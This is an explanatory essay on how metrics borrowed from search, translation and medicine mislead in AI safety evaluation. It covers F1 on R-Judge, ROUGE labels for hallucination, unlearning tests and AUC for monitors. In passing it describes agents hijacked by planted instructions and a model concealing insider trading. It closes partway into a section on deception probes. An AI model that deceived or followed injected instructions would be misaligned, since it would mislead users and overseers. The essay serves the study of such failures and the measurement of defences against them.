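# Risks of borrowing evaluation metrics from other fields for AI safety measurement

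## What does a metric assume, and why can it fail in a new field?

An evaluation metric is a rule for turning observations into a number that represents some property of the thing observed. AI safety researchers, who study how to keep AI systems from causing harm, need metrics for how often a model refuses dangerous requests, how well a monitor detects harmful actions, and how closely an explanation matches what happens inside a network. Most of the metrics they use came from other fields. Precision and recall come from search engines, the ROC curve from signal detection, BLEU from machine translation, kappa from studies of agreement between human coders, and item response theory from school examinations. Each was designed for particular data and particular decisions, and a safety test may involve different ones.

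A simple example is the F1 score, which comes from information retrieval, the field behind search engines. It combines recall (the share of relevant documents that a system finds) with precision (the share of returned documents that are relevant). Yuan, He and colleagues (2024) used it in *R-Judge* to rank language models as safety monitors. They collected 569 records of AI agents at work (language models that act through tools such as e-mail or a web browser) and asked eleven models to label each record "safe" or "unsafe". Their only stated reason for ranking by F1 is that it follows practice in binary classification "such as information retrieval".

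In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) reran R-Judge, whose current version has 571 records, and got usable answers from 21 models released in 2024 and 2025. They also scored a policy that answers "unsafe" every time, which reached 0.690 on a scale from 0 to 1. Five of the 21 models scored lower, although all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent. Under the same formula, a search engine that returned every page on the web would score almost 0. The problem must therefore lie in the conditions in which the formula is used.

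### Counting hits and errors

The monitor looks for unsafe records, so "unsafe" is the positive class. An unsafe record is a true positive if the model flags it and a false negative if it doesn't. A safe record is a false positive if the model flags it and a true negative if it doesn't. The confusion table below gives these four counts for the always-"unsafe" policy and for o3-mini, an OpenAI model that recognised safe records better than any other in the panel. The counts are calculated from the rates that Wang and colleagues report, rounded to whole records.

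| | Always "unsafe" | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|
| True positives | 301 | 167 |
| False negatives | 0 | 134 |
| False positives | 270 | 8 |
| True negatives | 0 | 262 |
| Precision | 0.527 | 0.954 |
| Recall | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| F1 | 0.690 | 0.702 |
| Specificity | 0 | 0.97 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.50 | 0.76 |

Precision is TP/(TP + FP) and recall is TP/(TP + FN). F1 is their harmonic mean, which works out as

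$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}.$$

The metric does not count true negatives. The 262 safe records that o3-mini correctly let through help its score only because they are not false alarms, and the scores in the two columns differ by just 0.012 even though the columns describe very different behaviour. Specificity, the share of safe records that a model recognises as safe, reflects this difference in behaviour, as does balanced accuracy, the average of recall and specificity.

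The figure of 0.690 can be calculated without an experiment. A policy that flags everything has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the base rate π, the share of cases that are positive, so its F1 is 2π/(1 + π). With 52.7% of records unsafe, this gives 0.690. It would give 0.02 with 1% unsafe and 0.95 with 90%.

### Four choices inside a metric

Later users of a metric tend to inherit, without noticing, its designer's assumptions about four things: the ground truth (the labels treated as correct), the score a system would get by chance, the population on which people will use the metric (with its base rate), and the decision the number will inform. These assumptions are reasonable for F1 in web search, but R-Judge changes all four.

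Ground truth was never fully reliable in search either. In the early years of TREC, a series of retrieval competitions, the organisers judged only those documents that some system had already returned. Powers (2015) recalls in *What the F-measure doesn't measure* that a later and better system could then lose precision for finding a relevant document that all the earlier ones had missed. In R-Judge, F1 is calculated as if the consensus of trained annotators were correct. The annotators also made some of the safe records by replacing the risky action in unsafe ones. It is fairly easy to judge whether a page is about water, but judging whether an agent should have switched off every device in a house, including security cameras, depends on what the annotators think the user would have wanted.

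When F1 is used in a new field, the most visible change is in its chance level, the score earned by marking every case positive. F1 leaves out true negatives, which suits web search because users don't care about irrelevant pages and there are too many to count. If 100 pages in a million are relevant, returning all million earns an F1 of 0.0002, which is close enough to zero to ignore. In a test where half the cases are positive, marking every case positive earns an F1 of two thirds.

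Yuan and colleagues chose that base rate on purpose. They write that visible risks are rare in today's agent applications, and they tried to balance safe and unsafe records to compare models fairly. That is a sensible way to build a test, but the score then applies only to data with a similar balance. Suppose o3-mini kept the same recall and specificity on 10,000 records, of which 100 were unsafe. It would catch about 55 of the unsafe records and raise about 293 false alarms. Precision would fall from 0.95 to 0.16 and F1 from 0.70 to 0.25, even though the model had not changed.

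F1 gives precision and recall equal weight. The information scientist C. J. van Rijsbergen derived the measure behind it in the 1970s from the trade-off a searcher is willing to make between the two. Safety monitoring has no such searcher. A miss may leak bank details and a false alarm may interrupt an errand, but the formula doesn't account for how much harm each error does.

Developers may also use a leaderboard to choose which model to deploy as an agent, which takes the borrowed metric further than the R-Judge paper did. Wang and colleagues compared R-Judge with AgentHarm, a benchmark that scores how much of a harmful task an agent carries out. Among 18 models, Llama-3.1-8B had the best AgentHarm safety score, 0.89, but on R-Judge it recognised only 4% of the harmless records as harmless (its specificity). Across all 18 models, the rank correlation between AgentHarm safety and R-Judge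 specificity was 0.02, though the true figure could be some way from zero because there were so few models and each was run only once per benchmark. Judging a record and acting well are different behaviours, so the mismatch doesn't make either benchmark wrong, but a developer who reads one score as the other could pick the wrong model.

*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes the same mistake with road data. California required companies that test self-driving cars to report every "disengagement", a moment when the automated system gives up control. The paper points out that the state collected these reports to describe testing activity, and that companies choose their own routes, vehicles and conditions. The counts may therefore be accurate but provide little evidence about whose car is safer. *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation*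 (2026) sets a strict general rule that a reader who applies new base rates, new costs or a new way of adding up results is using the score in a new way, and that this use needs its own evidence.

### The score to beat

Some metrics have a fixed chance level. Many detectors give each case a score, such as a probability of being unsafe, and the user chooses the threshold above which to raise the alarm. A lower threshold catches more unsafe cases but also flags more safe ones. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows this trade-off across all thresholds, with the false positive rate, FP/(FP + TN), on the horizontal axis and recall on the vertical axis. The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half.

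Suppose three unsafe records score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two safe ones score 0.5 and 0.2. There are six pairs of one unsafe and one safe record, and the unsafe record scores higher in five of them, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. A detector that gives every record the same score ties on every pair and gets 0.5, whatever the base rate. For a model that answers only yes or no, the AUC equals balanced accuracy. Using the AUC settles one of the four matters but leaves the ground truth, the population and the decision open.

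With F1 and many other metrics, the user has to work out the floor by scoring a content-free baseline, which is a rule that ignores whatever the metric is supposed to test. "Always unsafe" is one such rule. Powers gives another from the study of grammar. The English word "water" is a noun about 90% of the time, so a program that always calls it a noun has a recall of 100% and a precision of 90%. Developers had found that they could raise a parser's F-score by making it guess instead of analyse.

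The right content-free rule to compare models against isn't obvious. Yuan and colleagues reported a chance level for R-Judge based on a coin flip, which earns an F1 of 51.3%. But *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (2014) proves that a classifier with no information maximizes its expected F1 by calling everything positive. At R-Judge's base rate, that rule earns 69.0%. Of the eleven original models, only GPT-4o scores higher, at 74.45%, though three others beat the coin flip.

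Llama-2-7b was one of the three models that passed the coin-flip comparison. On the records where an outside attacker had planted instructions for the agent, it flagged 91.5% of the unsafe cases but recognised only 7.5% of the safe ones. The average of those two rates is 49.5%, no better than guessing, yet its F1 on those records was the third highest of the eleven models.

The check takes almost no effort and catches unexpected flaws. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) applied it to an AI agent that moves database code from Oracle's system to PostgreSQL. An agent that produced nothing outscored the real one on every headline metric published up to that point. One metric compared the old code's behaviour with the new code's and counted two empty outputs as perfectly similar, and the original code produced no output in 11 of the first 20 test units. The resulting rule is that a metric should serve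 as a headline only if a working agent beats the empty one on it, and that nobody should train or tune a system against a metric that fails this test.

*RECOM* (2026), a comparison of automatic metrics for answers to questions on Reddit, tested whether each metric separated real answers from random ones. This is a low bar, because a metric that passes responds to the topic of an answer but may not measure its quality.

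### Reliability and validity

Researchers in education and psychology have argued about such problems for a century. They use the term "construct" for a property that a score is supposed to measure and that nobody can observe directly. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) contrasts a construct with a criterion, which people can observe. For example, mathematical reasoning is a construct, while accuracy on the exercises in a particular algebra textbook is a criterion. In R-Judge, the number of correct labels is a criterion, and "risk awareness", which Yuan and colleagues say they measure, is a construct.

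*Reliability in Educational Measurement* (2026) defines reliability as the consistency of scores when someone repeats the measurement. What counts as a repetition is partly a choice. AERA's *Reliability/Precision and Errors of Measurement* (2014), a chapter of the testing profession's standards, treats both differences between qualified raters and random differences between alternate forms of a test as error. For a language model, a repetition might be a second run, a reworded prompt or another grader.

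High reliability is easy to achieve and can mean very little. The always-"unsafe" policy scores 0.690 on every run. *AI Measurement Science*, a 2026 Stanford textbook by Truong and Koyejo, gives a more realistic example, in which an LLM judge (a language model that grades other models' output) can systematically favour an answer because of its place in the order. That bias can repeat consistently from run to run, and a reliability analysis will not expose it.

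Validity concerns whether a score supports the conclusion that people draw from it, and theorists disagree about what it is a property of. *The concept of validity*, by Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, treats it as a property of the test. A test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. By this definition, R-Judge is a valid test of risk awareness only if differences in awareness cause the differences in models' F1 scores. Llama-2-7b's score seems to come in good part from a readiness to say "unsafe". The textbook's chapter *Intervention* diagrams the idea with an arrow from ability to score, then lists other factors that can affect the score without passing through ability, such as training data that included the test questions and the format of the prompt.

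The rival view treats validity as a property of an argument about test scores. The professional standards for educational testing define it as the degree to which evidence and theory support an interpretation of scores for a proposed use, so a test can be valid for one purpose but not another. Shepard (2016) defends this definition because it treats interpretation and use as a single idea. Critics respond that what a score means and how it should be used are separate questions, and that a definition that combines them addresses neither well.

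Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, apply the argument view to machine learning. A score implies very little unless it is combined with certain assumptions. They propose stating the conclusion, listing the assumptions it needs, gathering evidence for and against each, and then narrowing the conclusion to what the evidence supports. Even the modest claim that a model would do about as well on new cases of the same kind requires that the test data be independent of the model, that the cases be drawn independently from one distribution, and that there be enough of them.

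R-Judge already has trouble meeting the second condition if the fresh cases are supposed to come from ordinary agent use, because 414 of its 569 records come from a single earlier benchmark, InjecAgent. Its results can still support claims about how models compare on similar records, but claims about agents in general need more evidence.

Freiesleben and Zezulka treat the two views as complementary: the causal view defines validity, and the argument view describes how to assess it. In practice, the views differ less than the polemics suggest. Truong and Koyejo adopt the causal definition as their standard but concede that different causal structures can produce identical data, so researchers still have to build the case for validity from accumulated evidence. The argument view is more useful for borrowed metrics because borrowing changes a metric's use but not its formula.

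Salaudeen and colleagues sort the evidence by the question it answers. Content evidence shows whether the test items cover the cases that the construct includes, which for an agent monitor means ordinary mistakes as well as planted attacks. Criterion evidence shows whether the score agrees with, or predicts, an outcome already accepted as a standard. Convergent evidence shows whether the score rises and falls with other measures of the same construct. Discriminant evidence shows whether it diverges from measures of something else, such as general knowledge. They also defend imperfect metrics, since a score that cannot support a broad claim may still support a narrower one and would be wasted if discarded.

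### Why people borrow, and how seldom they justify it

Borrowing a metric is often reasonable. An established metric has known properties, any statistics package can compute it, and readers can compare the result with others. Medicine took ROC analysis from signal processing, as *Evaluation* (2020) notes, and made it a standard. Salaudeen and colleagues credit shared benchmarks with giving universities and companies a common measure, and observe that methods that improve scores across several benchmarks tend to help on new tasks too.

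Each of these advantages has limits. A metric's known properties help only those who look them up, and the fact that F1 can reward constant answers was published ten years before R-Judge. F1 also spread partly through habit. Powers traces its spread to two series of competitions, one of them TREC, and complains that publishing in the field without it has become nearly impossible. Scores with the same name may not be comparable, either. *AISafetyBenchExplorer* (2026), a catalogue of safety benchmarks, found that familiar labels such as "accuracy", "F1" and "safety score" often cover different graders, units of analysis and ways of combining scores.

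*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives an idea of how much justification is usual for language model benchmarks. The review started from 46,114 papers published at six leading conferences up to 2024 and narrowed them to 445 that introduced a benchmark. Twenty-nine specialists coded these papers against a fixed list of questions. Only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and 53.4% offered evidence of construct validity. The second figure is generous, since the evidence could include authors' own suggestions that their design captured what users want.

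These percentages are less reliable than their decimals imply, since two reviewers who coded the same 46 papers reached an average chance-corrected agreement of just 0.524. The most common metric by far was exact matching against a correct answer (81.3%), which few would call a borrowed metric, so the review is evidence about the field's general habits.

Safety benchmarks do no better. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann et al., 2026) examined 210 safety benchmarks and found that 81% cover only predefined risks, such as a fixed list of prompts meant to trick a model into misbehaving. In the terms used above, that is a choice of population, and a model can do well on it while failing in ways that nobody listed. The paper also found that 79% reduce safety to the share of tests passed or failed, which suits a decision only if every failure is equally harmful. Only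 36 of the 210 benchmarks distinguish between degrees of harm, and 14 of those give a principled reason for the scale they use.

Yu and colleagues found that only 38% of the benchmarks tie their definitions or stand-in measures to an established framework, a regulation or a social standard. They coded the papers by hand and call their counts indicative, but the margins are wide enough that a few miscoded papers would not matter.

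Similarly, *Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics* (2026) reports that researchers in explainable AI (XAI) rarely validate a metric for explanations of AI systems outside the setting for which they developed it. It proposes that every new metric come with a written list of its assumptions and the ways a method could raise its score without improving.

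## Can word-overlap scores such as BLEU and ROUGE tell whether an answer is true or safe?

BLEU and ROUGE score a text by counting the words it shares with a reference, a good answer written by a person. BLEU (2002) comes from machine translation and ROUGE (2004) from automatic summarisation. Their inventors checked them against human ratings in those fields. AI safety researchers have since used them to decide whether a model's answer is true, whether it is a hallucination (a fluent statement that is false or unsupported), and whether a model still holds data that its developers tried to remove.

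### How BLEU and ROUGE-L work

Suppose someone asks a chatbot about two medicines that react badly with each other. The reference answer is "No, you should not take these two medicines together", and the chatbot replies "Yes, you should take these two medicines together". Without punctuation, the reference has nine words and the reply has eight.

BLEU first splits the reply into n-grams, which are runs of one to four consecutive words. For each length, it calculates the share of the reply's n-grams that also occur in the reference.

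| Length of run | Runs in the reply | Also in the reference | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 word | 8 | 7 | 7/8 |
| 2 words | 7 | 5 | 5/7 |
| 3 words | 6 | 3 | 3/6 |
| 4 words | 5 | 2 | 2/5 |

BLEU also clips the counts, so an n-gram is counted at most as many times as it appears in the reference. If "medicines" appears once in the reference, a reply made up of that word repeated eight times gets a one-word precision of 1/8 instead of 8/8.

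The next step is the geometric mean of the four precisions, which is 0.59 here. Precision alone would favour very short replies, which have few words to get wrong, so BLEU multiplies the mean by a brevity penalty. If c is the length of the reply and r the length of the reference,

$$\text{BLEU} = \min\left(1,\; e^{\,1-r/c}\right)\cdot\left(p_1\,p_2\,p_3\,p_4\right)^{1/4}.$$

The penalty is 0.88, so the dangerous reply scores 0.52 on a scale from 0 to 1. The safe reply "Combining them is dangerous" shares no words with the reference and scores 0.

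ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. For the dangerous reply, that sequence is the seven words "you should take these two medicines together". Recall is 7/9, precision is 7/8, and F1 is 0.82. The safe reply again scores 0.

The dangerous reply differs from the reference only in saying "Yes" instead of "No" and leaving out "not", and both formulas give those words the same weight as "these" and "two". Adding differently worded reference answers could raise the safe reply's score, but it would not lower the dangerous reply's score.

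### What the inventors tested

*The Illusion of a Perfect Metric* (Oliva, Correia and colleagues, 2025) traces how researchers first validated BLEU on Chinese-English translation and ROUGE on summaries from a series of competitions held from 2001 to 2003. In both cases, they averaged each system's scores over many texts and checked whether systems with higher averages also had higher human ratings. A metric's errors on single sentences can cancel out in these averages, as long as no system makes a mistake the metric misses, such as dropping the word "not", much more often than its rivals. This evidence supports using such scores to rank translation systems, but a safety test often needs a verdict on each answer, and the few answers that matter most may barely change the average.

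Later results were mixed even for summaries. Rankel and colleagues (2013) found that ROUGE-1, which counts single shared words, was the weakest variant on news summaries and ROUGE-4 the strongest, but Peyrard and colleagues (2017) found on other data that ROUGE-1 correlated best with human ratings. Novikova and colleagues (2017) reported that overlap scores were useful for identifying poor systems but less useful for separating middling ones from good ones. Liguori and colleagues (2023) scored programs that generate harmful code, the closest work to safety in the review by Oliva and colleagues. BLEU-4 and ROUGE-4, the usual choices for that task, were not good estimates of whether the code was correct. Exact matching and edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one text into another, agreed best with human ratings.

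### TruthfulQA: comparing an answer with truths and falsehoods

An overlap score can be improved by comparing answers with false references as well as true ones. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) tried this on 817 questions that invite popular misconceptions, such as whether cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. Each question had several true and false reference answers. The automatic score was the similarity between a model's answer and the closest true reference, minus its similarity to the closest false one. Answers with a positive score counted as true.

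If the false references for the medicine question included "Yes, you should take these two medicines together", the dangerous reply would get 0.82 − 1 = −0.18 with ROUGE-L and be correctly classified as false. "Combining them is dangerous" would still get 0 − 0 = 0, so it would be classified as neither true nor false.

Lin, Hilton and Evans measured similarity with ROUGE-1 and BLEURT, a neural network trained to predict human ratings of similarity, though the same subtraction works with BLEU. They also trained a model, GPT-judge, to label answers as true or false, using data that included about 15,500 model answers with human labels. The table below shows how often each method matched the human label. The second column, calculated from their figures, shows the better of two baselines that ignore what the answer says: labeling every answer true or labeling every answer false.

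| Answers from | Constant label | ROUGE-1 | BLEURT | GPT-judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, default prompt | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| GPT-3, "helpful" prompt | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| GPT-3, "harmful" prompt | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.94 |
| GPT-3, long-form prompt | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| A human participant | 0.94 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.90 |

ROUGE did well on the helpful prompt, probably in part because over a third of those answers were uninformative replies such as "No comment", which are easy to match. On long answers it did barely better than giving every answer the same label, and with the harmful prompt it did worse than that. On the human participant's answers, 94% of which were true, labeling every answer true would have beaten ROUGE by 22 points and GPT-judge by about 5.

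The TruthfulQA paper's main results come from human ratings, and it offered automatic scores only as a cheaper substitute. Overlap scoring on TruthfulQA has since mostly fallen out of use. *Truth Knows No Language* (Calvo Figueras, Sagarzazu and colleagues, 2025) reports that by 2025 leaderboards most often used a multiple-choice version, which measures how much probability a model gives to the true reference answers compared with the false ones. The study compared this version with a trained LLM judge on human-labelled answers in five languages. The judge agreed with the human labels much more closely, with a Cohen's kappa (agreement beyond chance) of 0.74 in English and 0.60 in Basque.

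Multiple-choice tests avoid word matching, but a program can sometimes score well on them without reading the questions. Alex Turner (writing as TurnTrout, 2025) showed in *Gaming TruthfulQA* that a simple decision tree could score 79.6% on the benchmark's older multiple-choice version without seeing the questions. One weakness was that several wrong options were often paraphrases of each other, so a test taker could pick the odd one out. *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA*, the benchmark team's reply, introduced a version with one true and one false option per question. Nearly all models scored higher on it than on the old version, which suggests that they had not been relying on the trick.

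The new version still contains surface cues to which answers are true. *Judging by the Cover*, from September 2026, describes a classifier that uses six surface features of an answer, such as its length and number of negations, without using the question. It identifies true answers with 68.9% accuracy, compared with 50% by chance. A quarter of the true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones. The paper provides a cleaned set of 476 of the 790 pairs, on which the same classifier's accuracy falls to 52.2%.

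### When ROUGE decides what counts as a hallucination

Researchers have also used ROUGE to test hallucination detectors. The usual measure of a detector's success is the AUC, which requires labels showing which answers are wrong. Human labels cost money, so many researchers instead labeled an answer a hallucination if it had low overlap with a reference answer.

Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues (2025) tested this practice in *The Illusion of Progress*. They had two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, answer questions from three standard datasets, then labelled each answer in two ways. The first method, taken from earlier work, counted an answer as a hallucination if its ROUGE-L F1 score was below 0.3. In the second, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini judged whether the answer agreed in meaning with the reference and marked it correct, incorrect or refused. Refusals counted as hallucinations.

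When the reference is a single word, the F1 threshold of 0.3 labels every answer of six or more words a "hallucination", even if it is correct. An answer of n words that contains the reference word has an F1 of 2/(n + 1), which is below 0.3 once n reaches six. For a question about when *Pride and Prejudice* was written, the reference was "1813". The model answered in 12 words that Jane Austen wrote it and that it came out in 1813, which scores only 0.15. The threshold can also accept a wrong answer. For a question about the length of a television season, "23 episodes" scores 0.5 against the reference "24 episodes" and passes as correct.

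Mistral's accuracy on NQ-Open, a set of real Google queries, was 7.8% under the ROUGE labels and 39.0% under the judge's labels. The detectors' AUCs also differed between the two sets of labels, as these results for Mistral on NQ-Open show.

| Detector | AUC with ROUGE labels | AUC with judge labels |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity (how improbable the model found its own words) | 0.852 | 0.584 |
| Eigenscore (a statistic of internal activations) | 0.873 | 0.669 |
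| eRank (another such statistic) | 0.925 | 0.678 |
| Semantic entropy (how much the meaning varies over ten answers) | 0.836 | 0.729 |
| Length of the answer | 0.934 | 0.634 |

The paper reports that perplexity's AUC fell by 45.9%, but this is the drop divided by the lower score. The AUC fell by 31% relative to its starting value, and its margin above the chance level of 0.5 shrank by about three quarters.

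Counting the words in an answer beat every detector in the table when ROUGE supplied the labels. With the judge's labels, word count did worse than three of the four detectors, but still better than chance because wrong answers tended to be longer.

These are the worst cases. For Llama, perplexity and semantic entropy scored slightly higher under the judge's labels when averaged over the three datasets. The gap also shrank for most detectors when the prompt included five sample answers, which led the models to reply in the short style of the references.

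Janiak and colleagues then manipulated the test by repeating the sentences in Mistral's answers, which made the answers longer but added no facts. On NQ-Open, the AUC rose from 0.852 to 0.935 after one repetition and to 0.964 after four. Someone could therefore make a detector look better by making the model repeat itself.

All of this depends on the judge being more accurate than ROUGE. To check, Janiak and colleagues had three people rate 200 of Mistral's answers, chosen because ROUGE and the judge disagreed on them. The raters agreed with 74% of the judge's hallucination labels and only 40% of ROUGE's. Because of how the answers were chosen, these figures show which method to prefer when the two disagree, but they overstate how often ROUGE is wrong on ordinary answers.

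ROUGE also looks better without the fixed threshold. Used as a graded score, it separated the answers the judge called correct from the rest with an AUC of 0.88 for Llama and 0.83 for Mistral. This was better than BERTScore, a newer metric that uses a neural network to compare meanings. BLEU's AUCs were only 0.62 and 0.68, perhaps because many reference answers are too short to contain a run of four words.

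### Why the errors do not cancel out

In *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) proved that if labelling errors are unrelated to a detector's scores, they add noise and at worst pull its AUC towards 0.5, but don't favour one detector over another. If the errors and the scores both depend on some third factor, however, the ranking of detectors becomes biased.

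Answer length can make a detector look more accurate than it is when ROUGE-L supplies the labels. One common detector multiplies together the probabilities that the model gave to each word and treats a low product as a sign of doubt. If every word has a probability of 0.9, a five-word answer gets 0.59 and a twenty-word answer gets 0.12. The detector therefore flags a correct but wordy answer as doubtful, and ROUGE-L labels the same answer wrong, also because of its length. This agreement counts as a success for the detector even though the answer is correct.

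Across four models and four datasets, Santilli and colleagues found that detectors that only measured length were competitive under most overlap labels but came last under LLM judges. Length did better in the tests by Janiak and colleagues. In their runs with sample answers, the average length of Mistral's replies reached an AUC of 0.71 under judge labels, slightly above Eigenscore. How well length predicts errors seems to vary with the model and the prompt, but both groups found that ROUGE exaggerates it.

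Four people also rated each of 450 answers. LLM judges agreed best with the raters, followed by a strict form of ROUGE-L that uses recall only and requires the whole reference to appear in the answer. Because recall ignores extra words, this version has no bias against long answers. A model could still exploit it by listing several possible answers, one of them correct.

Newer metrics have not solved the problem. *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested six kinds of hallucination metric on four datasets and 37 language models from five families, and found that the metrics correlated weakly with each other. For example, when Google's Gemma models declined to answer, a similarity metric scored them low and a GPT-4 judge scored them high. Two metrics appeared to perform well together on two sets of dialogues because both labelled every reply a hallucination,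 and most of the replies were.

GPT-4 agreed best with human labels on average, at 0.74, but the study used different statistics for yes-or-no judges and graded metrics, so small differences in score mean little. The study's main comparison with human labels leaves out ROUGE and BLEU, so it is only indirect evidence against them.

Some tests of this kind would remain flawed even with better labels. *PARALLAX* (2026) attributes much of the reported progress in hallucination detection to the way benchmarks present answers. In four of six widely used collections, detectors scored answers that the model had not generated, which raised AUCs by up to 0.43.

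### Testing whether a model has forgotten

Machine unlearning is the attempt to remove chosen training data, such as private records, from a finished model. A common test is TOFU, a set of questions about invented authors. Developers train a model on all the authors, try to make it forget some of them, and then ask it about those authors. *EvoMU* (2026), for example, scores the replies with ROUGE-L recall against the original answers and counts a lower score as better forgetting.

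Word-overlap scores can also mislead in tests of unlearning, which check whether a model has forgotten specific data. *Revisiting the Past* (2025) gives examples in which a model gets a fact about a supposedly forgotten author wrong but keeps the original phrasing, so ROUGE-L stays high and unlearning appears to have failed. Wrongly concluding that unlearning has succeeded is more worrying for safety. *Position* (2026) criticizes several papers for treating a failure to reproduce the answer as proof of unlearning, when the model may only be suppressing it. TOFU's original design guards against this error by comparing the model with one trained from scratch without the data.

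Unlike most borrowed metrics, ROUGE has been tested directly in its new role as a measure of unlearning. *OpenUnlearning* (2025) set out a test using models whose training the researchers controlled, so they knew what each model had learned. A good metric should distinguish models that saw the data from models that never did. It should also hold steady when researchers compress the model or briefly retrain it on the forgotten data. If the score then rises faster than it does for a model that never had the data, the metric failed to detect knowledge the model still had.

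*Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (2026) ran this test with 30 models trained on the data and 30 that were not. ROUGE separated them with an AUC of 0.72. It scored 0.93 out of 1 for robustness to compression but only 0.20 for robustness to retraining, and 0.46 overall. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026) ran a similar test on LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that handles images as well as text, and found nearly the opposite. BLEU ranked first of 13 metrics and ROUGE-L second, with an AUC of 0.87, a retraining score of 0.96 and an overall score of 0.92.

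Both tests used the same formula on different models and data. A developer who wants to use ROUGE on a third kind of model can't assume either result will hold and would have to repeat the test.

### Where overlap is the right measure

Overlap scores are most useful when the question is about wording. If a developer wants to know whether a model recites a patient's file or a page of a copyrighted novel, overlap scores measure that directly. MUSE, another unlearning benchmark, therefore tests verbatim memorisation separately from memorised knowledge. A long exact match is strong evidence that the model has stored the text, but a low score shows only that the model did not recite it in that test.

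Overlap scores are also fast and almost free to compute, and the same texts and settings give the same number. Oliva and colleagues consider them most useful when the output is short or has to follow a reference closely, which fits the result for harmful code.

LLM judges cost more and also make mistakes. GPT-judge tended to reject long answers that were true but hedged or indirect. Later judges can favour wordy or polished answers, and their verdicts may change with the prompt. A judge can also recreate the bias that Santilli and colleagues found in ROUGE if the same model produces the uncertainty scores and labels the answers. Santilli and colleagues still recommend LLM judges, provided that researchers first check them against human labels for each new task or dataset.

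## What does a high AUC say about a detector of rare bad behaviour?

The studies of ROUGE ranked hallucination detectors by AUC, so even with correct labels they would not have shown whether any detector was good enough to use. AUC is also often the main score reported for detectors of lies, hijacked agents and high-stakes requests. It measures how well a detector ranks bad cases above harmless ones, but someone who runs the detector needs to know how many bad cases it will catch and how many false alarms people will have to check. When bad cases are rare, a detector with a very high AUC can miss many of them and still raise too many false alarms.

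### From radar to AI monitors

ROC curves date from around the Second World War, when engineers used them to judge how well radar could separate real objects from false blips. *Bayes' theorem, the ROC diagram and reference values* traces their spread into signal detection theory and, from the early 1970s, into medicine. They suited medicine because two radiologists may read X-rays equally well but differ in caution. The more cautious one finds more tumours but also sends more healthy patients for tests. The two radiologists sit at different points on the same ROC curve, so the area under the curve (AUC) is the same for both.

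As Hand (2009) notes in *Measuring classifier performance*, AUC equals the average recall over all false positive rates from 0 to 1, with each rate counting equally. A monitor run on a million harmless transcripts at a false positive rate of 1% raises 10,000 false alarms. If nobody can check more than that, the monitor can't usefully run at any rate above 1%, yet those rates make up 99% of the range that AUC averages over.

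A detector with a high AUC may still catch nothing at low false positive rates. Suppose that one harmless transcript in a hundred scores higher than every deceptive transcript, perhaps because a user wants help with a spy novel, and all the other harmless ones score lower than every deceptive one. The AUC is 0.99, but recall is zero at every false positive rate below 1%.

AUC also depends only on the order of the scores, so calibration needs a separate check. If a detector is calibrated, about 90% of the transcripts it scores 0.9 are deceptive. The actual share can be only 2% without lowering the AUC, as long as the order is right.

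### A million transcripts, a hundred of them bad

A less contrived example assumes that the scores of harmless and bad transcripts follow two normal distributions with the same spread, whose means lie *d* standard deviations apart. Then

$$\text{AUC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right), \qquad \text{recall} = \Phi(d - z),$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and *z* is the threshold, in standard deviations above the harmless mean.

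An AUC of 0.99 requires *d* = 3.29. A false positive rate of 1% puts the threshold at *z* = 2.33, so recall is Φ(0.96), or 83%. If 100 of a million transcripts are bad, the detector raises 83 true alarms and about 10,000 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real. Lowering the false positive rate to 0.01% moves the threshold to *z* = 3.72 and leaves about 100 false alarms, but recall falls to 33%.

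| AUC | Recall at 1% false positives | Recall at 0.01% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 30% | 3% |
| 0.95 | 50% | 8% |
| 0.99 | 83% | 33% |
| 0.999 | 98% | 74% |

If half the transcripts were bad, the AUC would be the same, but 99% of the alarms at the first threshold would be real.

Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, measured this effect on detectors that look for agents following instructions planted by an outsider. They first audited eleven published evaluations. Where a test set mixed both classes, attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of it, and no evaluation varied that share. One of their own detectors had an AUC of 0.879. At its working threshold it caught 77% of hijacked runs and flagged 19% of the others. About half the runs in the test were hijacked, so roughly 80% of its alarms were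 correct. With π as the base rate,

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi \cdot \text{recall}}{\pi \cdot \text{recall} + (1-\pi)\cdot \text{FPR}},$$

and at a base rate of 2% the same detector's precision is 7.6%, or 12 false alarms for every real one.

### Deception probes at low false alarm rates

A probe is a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activations. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research tested probes on Llama-3.3-70B in situations such as concealing insider trading (*Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, 2025). According to Bajwa and Poesio (*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, 2026), the Apollo team found that logistic regression was the best method for separating deceptive replies from transcripts unrelated to deception.

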